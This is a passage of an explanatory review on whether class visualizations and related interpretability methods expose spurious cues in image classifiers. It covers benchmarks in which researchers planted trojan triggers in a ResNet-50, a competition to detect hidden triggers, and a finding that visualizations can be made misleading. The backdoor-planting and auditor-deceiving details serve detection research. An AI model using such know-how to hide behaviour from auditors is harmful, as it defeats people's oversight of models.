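When the prompt was only the class name, the classifier recognized the classes with contextual features half as often as the others, as one would expect if it needed the surroundings as well as the object. DEXTER's words helped with the classes with contextual features and made almost no difference to the others. But the gain of 20 images could be partly chance, because each group had only 15 classes and the counts varied greatly from class to class.

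Diffusion models can also supply test pictures. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) presents a method intended to generate pictures like those in Spurious ImageNet, which would avoid the need to filter large numbers of internet photographs.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a diffusion model to raise or lower one feature in a real photograph, with a penalty on changes to the object. For a feature that Singla and Feizi had marked as spurious for "fiddler crab", this added or removed sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in that class changed greatly. This is better evidence that the classifier depends on sand than adding noise to the background would be, because both versions still look like photographs.

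They also started from photographs of other classes. When they increased one of the components that Neuhaus and colleagues had found for "great white shark", only the surface of the water changed. The classifier then predicted "great white shark", although the image still clearly showed a fireboat or an alligator and no part of a shark.

In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues generated images to maximize the difference between the probabilities that two classifiers, a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and CLIP, gave the same class. CLIP labels an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. It labelled a generated image of a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and one of waffles "waffle iron". It made the same mistakes on real photographs of these scenes.

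This target works well for finding cues that only one classifier uses. But if two classifiers associate bird feeders with hummingbirds equally strongly, adding a feeder raises both probabilities and leaves the difference unchanged. Most of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found misled many classifiers, so comparing two classifiers this way would probably miss many of the cues they share.

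## How reliably do class visualizations expose spurious cues?

A class visualization that exposes one spurious cue may have missed others. To count the misses, researchers need a classifier whose spurious cues they already know, and the simplest way to get one is to plant the cues.

### Twelve planted cues

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve cues in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained it for two more passes over the photographs, after pairing certain triggers with wrong labels. Security researchers call such a planted association a trojan. The triggers were of three kinds:

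- Four were small pictures pasted into photographs. A smiley face, for example, went with the label "bullfrog".
- Four were styles. The researchers redrew whole photographs in the texture of elephant skin, for example, and labelled them "ice cream".
- Four were everyday objects already present in the photographs. Photographs with a fork got the label "cicada", and those with a doughnut got "spoonbill".

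The everyday objects most resemble real spurious cues, because the researchers changed only the labels. They also had the weakest effect, producing the planted answer on 31% to 43% of validation photographs, compared with 82% to 100% for the pasted pictures and styles.

The researchers then used nine methods to synthesize images for each planted class, and kept the ten images from each method that scored best on its objective. For each method, 100 participants saw the images and had to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 did the same task with the images from all nine methods together.

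Two of the methods were class visualizations that maximized the logit. One used the Fourier parameterization, and the other used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, similar to the one used to evolve fooling images in 2014. Two more methods visualized hidden units that contribute to the class. The other five searched for something that, when added to photographs of other classes, would make the network classify them as the planted class. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the cues of each kind.

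| Images shown | Pasted pictures | Styles | Everyday objects | All 12 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class logit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Class logit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Hidden units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Best single method (patches made with an image generator) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

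Both kinds of class visualization maximized the same logit in the same network, so the gap between 12% and 37% comes from their different constraints on the image. People did no better than guessing with the Fourier parameterization, which is a very common choice. The benchmark did not include visualizations that maximize the softmax probability.

The averages combine very different results for different cues. With the CPPN images, 97% of people found the smiley face and 83% the fork, but only 4% found the doughnut and 1% a strawberry that the researchers had pasted into photographs of red wolves. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so a score of 1% means that the images led nearly everyone to a wrong option. When a class visualization fails to show a cue, people may therefore think they have found a different one.

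Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP. For the CPPN images, CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was 12%, so an automatic evaluation would have missed what many people saw.

The planted cues may have been easier to find than real ones. The researchers note that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. For each everyday object, they relabelled about one photograph in 1,500, or about 800 fork photographs in a training set of 1.2 million. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs of a typical class, so forks would have made up more than a third of the "cicada" photographs. Anyone with the altered training set could have spotted them by looking. The benchmark is a fair test for people who have the network but not its training data, as often happens with a downloaded model.

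The researchers gave 16 heat-map methods more help by supplying photographs that contained a pasted trigger, then measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Most of the methods did at best slightly better than a simple edge detector.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, checked whether visualization methods give different results for normally and abnormally trained networks. The methods detected glaring abnormalities but struggled with subtle ones. They also often failed to identify the images that trigger the abnormal behaviour, such as those containing a spurious cue.

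### The 2024 competition

The benchmark led to a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to beat the 49% that people had reached with all nine methods together. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun's team set a new record on the twelve known cues. Entrants could also use any means to identify four secret cues that the organizers had planted: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

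| Entry | Approach | Secret cues found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | Patches from an image generator, with a clean network for comparison | 4 of 4 |
| Nicolson | Words the network is sensitive to, with a clean network for comparison | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and others | A patch, described in words and then refined by a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Class visualizations | 3 of 4 |
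| Nguyen | Natural patches that resemble synthetic ones | 1 of 4 |

The class visualizations did well here, and the one wrong answer, a Christmas tree instead of a potted plant, was close. But Tagade and Rumbelow had stopped maximizing the plain logit because they had found that it tended to hide subtle features, such as the planted cues, behind the stronger features the network had learned from real photographs of the class. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores size, and added a term that rewarded variety among the images. These changes reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

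The two entries that found every secret cue compared the altered network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, for example, ranked words by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than the clean one was. This works for planted cues because a version of the network without them exists. For a cue that comes from ImageNet, an ordinary ImageNet classifier is a poor comparison because it has probably learned the cue too.

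Moore's and Yun's teams also penalized patches that resembled the target class. A class visualization has no such penalty, so the optimizer can raise the "cicada" logit by producing an image of a cicada. That image wouldn't show whether forks also affect the logit.

Stylistic cues remained very hard to find. Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can help people find pasted pictures and everyday objects, but that either current methods cannot show stylistic cues or people cannot recognize them. This matters because real classifiers may rely on the lighting, grain or colour cast of the photographs in a class.

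*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a later competition at the same conference, where entrants in 2025 tried to reconstruct triggers hidden in time-series forecasting models instead of image models.

### Can people predict a network's response?

Another way to test visualizations is to ask people to predict what a network will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for hidden channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with real photographs, and they were also faster and more confident with the photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image,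 accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%, respectively. Experts did no better than lay people.

The photographs had an advantage in this task because the new pictures were also photographs that produced extreme responses. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, its strongest photographs will show whole dogs, so someone who thinks it responds to dogs will still usually choose correctly. But a person looking for spurious cues needs to know whether the channel responds to the eyes or to the whole dog.

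Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that ability more directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a different part of each with a square. One square was placed to lower the channel's response as much as possible, and the other to lower it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the stronger response.

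| What participants saw beforehand | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Real photographs, optimized images and photographs together, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% to 67% |
| Nothing | 60% |

Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63% accuracy. Optimized images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. This counts against the claim that optimization lets people see causes where photographs show only correlations.

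Both studies tested hidden channels. With a class output, people already know from the class name what it should respond to, so they only need to learn what else it responds to. The figures of 82% and 67% are therefore not success rates for finding spurious cues. But people probably also have trouble judging which part of a class visualization matters. In Fel and colleagues' similar test with class outputs, MACO visualizations helped people, but Fourier ones did not help significantly. Seeing several images probably helps with classes too, since a class usually has more kinds of example than one picture can show.

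### Matching the statistics of real photographs

VITAL, the 2025 method of Görgün and colleagues, discourages repeated fragments of an object by comparing the image with a random selection of photographs of the class. It works on the activations of each channel in a few chosen layers:

1. Sort the channel's activations over all positions in the image, from highest to lowest.
2. Do the same for each photograph, and average the sorted lists.
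3. Change the image to reduce the mean squared difference between its list and the average list.

Suppose an "eye" channel has four positions, and its average sorted list over the photographs is 3, 1, 0, 0. An image with eyes everywhere might have the list 3, 3, 3, 3. The differences are 0, 2, 3 and 3, so the penalty is (0 + 4 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5.5. An image with one eye and the list 3, 0, 0, 0 has a penalty of 0.25. The eye's location doesn't affect the penalty, because sorting discards the positions.

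The researchers compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO, and DeepInversion, an older method that combines the class score with feature statistics. They made images of ImageNet classes and counted how many images the visualized network and CLIP each classified as the intended class.

| Images | ResNet-50, by the network itself | ResNet-50, by CLIP | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16), by the network itself | Vision transformer, by CLIP |
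|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | Not compatible | Not compatible |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs that the network classified correctly | | 69.1% | | 64.8% |

The Fourier and MACO images maximized the class logit but were not selective, since the same network usually assigned them to another class. MACO did much better in Fel and colleagues' own tests, so its success evidently depends heavily on the network and the settings.

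In a study with 58 people, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted its class name. VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In a harder part of the study, participants described images without seeing the class names. A program that compares the meanings of texts then scored how similar each description was to the class name. Even the weakest 5% of VITAL's images scored close to 0.5, against about 0.25 for the other methods.

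These tests measure whether people and CLIP recognize the class, not whether the image shows what the classifier relies on. VITAL could produce a convincing image that gets this wrong. Suppose a cow classifier has one feature for horns and one for grass, and its cow logit is 2·horns. In cow photographs, the horns feature averages 1 and the grass feature averages 0.8. Maximizing the logit adds horns but does not reward grass. Matching the photographs adds grass until its activation reaches 0.8, even though grass has no effect on the logit.

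Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem, writing that matching activations would encourage background features. Their example is a hidden unit for an animal's face that picks up grass. To prevent this, they multiply each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit before matching. In the cow example, with relevance equal to the weight, the targets become 2 for horns and 0 for grass, so matching no longer encourages grass. They use this method mainly for hidden units but also tried it for classes. How well it works depends on the relevance estimates, which come from a kind of heat map.

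VITAL's relevance weighting cannot add a cue that is missing from the reference photographs. In the network with planted cues, a VITAL visualization of "cicada" based on ordinary photographs of cicadas would have no reason to include a fork, even if forks strongly raised the logit. A logit visualization could reveal the fork. VITAL may therefore be better at showing how a classifier represents familiar examples of a class than at finding unexpected cues. Neither its user study nor its main comparisons tested it on planted cues.

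A newer method, *ProDG* (2026), makes example images of a class from a frozen network's weights, without any photographs. It was designed to explain networks whose training data are private, as in healthcare, but it also avoids copying backgrounds from reference photographs.

### Do optimized images and photographs activate the same units?

Even a recognizable class visualization may activate a network differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), using Fourier-style visualizations of InceptionV1's class outputs. In each layer, they used a rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activated the units. They then rescaled the results so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

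The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that an image optimized for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because the optimizer was raising an output computed from those layers.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs. This is a reason for caution about using them to find spurious cues, but it does not rule that use out. If an image full of fork prongs raises the "cicada" logit, forks may well do the same in photographs, even if the rest of the image activates the early layers unusually. But the logit could also be responding to some pattern in the image that no real fork has. VITAL would probably score higher on this test because it directly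 matches activations in several layers, but for the same reason a high score would be weaker evidence in its favour.

They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the images with the highest and lowest responses. If a unit's response always lies between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, knowing the two extreme images and their responses doesn't improve this guarantee, because for any rule that predicts responses from those images, there is a network with the same extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some input.

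For example, two classifiers could both respond most strongly to the same picture of a cow on grass, so their visualizations would be identical. But grass alone might produce 90% of the maximum response in one classifier and almost none in the other, in which case only the first would classify an empty meadow as a cow.

The theorem describes the worst case for someone who knows nothing else about the network. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance with optimized images, so real networks are evidently more predictable than that. Still, the cow example is realistic enough to matter. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other evidence such as photographs. They also show that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

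### Missed cues and false cues

A class visualization can fail to show a cue that the classifier uses, or show one that it does not use.

A visualization can easily fail to show a cue when stronger features compete with it for space. Suppose an image has 49 patches, and each can show either part of a cicada, which adds 3 to the class logit, or part of a fork, which adds 1. The image with the highest logit has 49 pieces of cicada and no fork, even though forks are also evidence for the class. Making several images helps only if something forces them to differ. The choice of target can also hide a cue. If rival classes share a background, its effects on the logits can cancel in the probability. Visualizing the logit can also miss a background cue, because the logit's zero point is arbitrary.

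False cues often come from the prior. An image generator may add a sunset, and matching photographs may add grass. People can also see a cue that isn't there, as the 1% score for the strawberry suggests. Görgün and colleagues found that the "pineapple" class relies on hidden units whose images look like groups of fruit, and they interpret this as a sign of overfitting. Their interpretation is plausible because many of the training photographs show such groups, but it rests only on pictures until someone tests it by removing the other fruit from photographs of pineapples.

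The same experiment on real photographs can check for both errors. To test a cue that a visualization shows, one removes it from photographs of the class and adds it to photographs of other classes. If neither change affects the classifier's outputs, the cue is probably false. Photographs of the class are a good source of candidates for missed cues, because anything that often appears beside the object can be removed and tested in the same way. Searching for patches that change the classifier's answer on photographs of other classes may find cues that are absent from the available photographs.

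### Measuring the effect in real photographs

The same edit can affect the logit z_c, the probability p_c and the accuracy differently. The invented classifier from earlier had the logits 2·cow + 1.5·grass, 2·sheep + 1.5·grass and 2·camel + 1.5·desert. The table shows how some edits affect its outputs.

| Edit | Cow logit | Cow probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the grass behind a cow | 3.5 → 2 | 0.86 → 0.79 | Cow → cow |
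| The same, if sheep is the only rival class | 3.5 → 2 | 0.88 → 0.88 | Cow → cow |
| The same, with all three classes, after subtracting 1.5·grass from every logit | 2 → 2 | 0.86 → 0.79 | Cow → cow |
| Replace grass with desert behind a half-hidden cow | 2.5 → 1 | 0.69 → 0.33 | Cow → camel |

If removing a cue lowers the class's logit but not its probability, the cue supports the other classes as much as this one. If removing it lowers the probability but not the logit, either the cue works by lowering the other classes' logits, or the logits' zero point hides its effect on this class. Only the last edit changes the answer, so only that one would affect accuracy. When a probability is close to 1, the log-odds are more informative. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 looks negligible, but it lowers the log-odds from 9.2 to 6.9.

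The edit can also affect the result, because whatever replaces the grass may raise the score of some class. A control edit of the same size to a part of the photograph that should not matter shows how much of the change comes from editing alone.

Testing a suspected cue also requires many photographs. In the competition's network, a chair changed the answer to "coho salmon" in only 17.6% of validation photographs, even though the organizers had planted the association deliberately. A test on ten photographs would show no such change about one time in seven. With 100 photographs, the measured rate would have a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

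Counting only changed answers can make a real cue look unimportant. In another experiment, Casper, Li and their co-authors pasted small natural pictures into photographs and counted how often a ResNet-18 switched to a chosen class, subtracting the share of unedited photographs it already assigned to that class. For pairs of classes that the network often confused, 6.9% of 50,000 selected pictures worked on at least half of the photographs. In one example, pictures of young children made the network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. As a control, they selected pictures in the same way from the centres of photographs of the target class. Only 10.4% of these worked on at least half of the photographs, so even pieces of the real object usually fell short of that rate.
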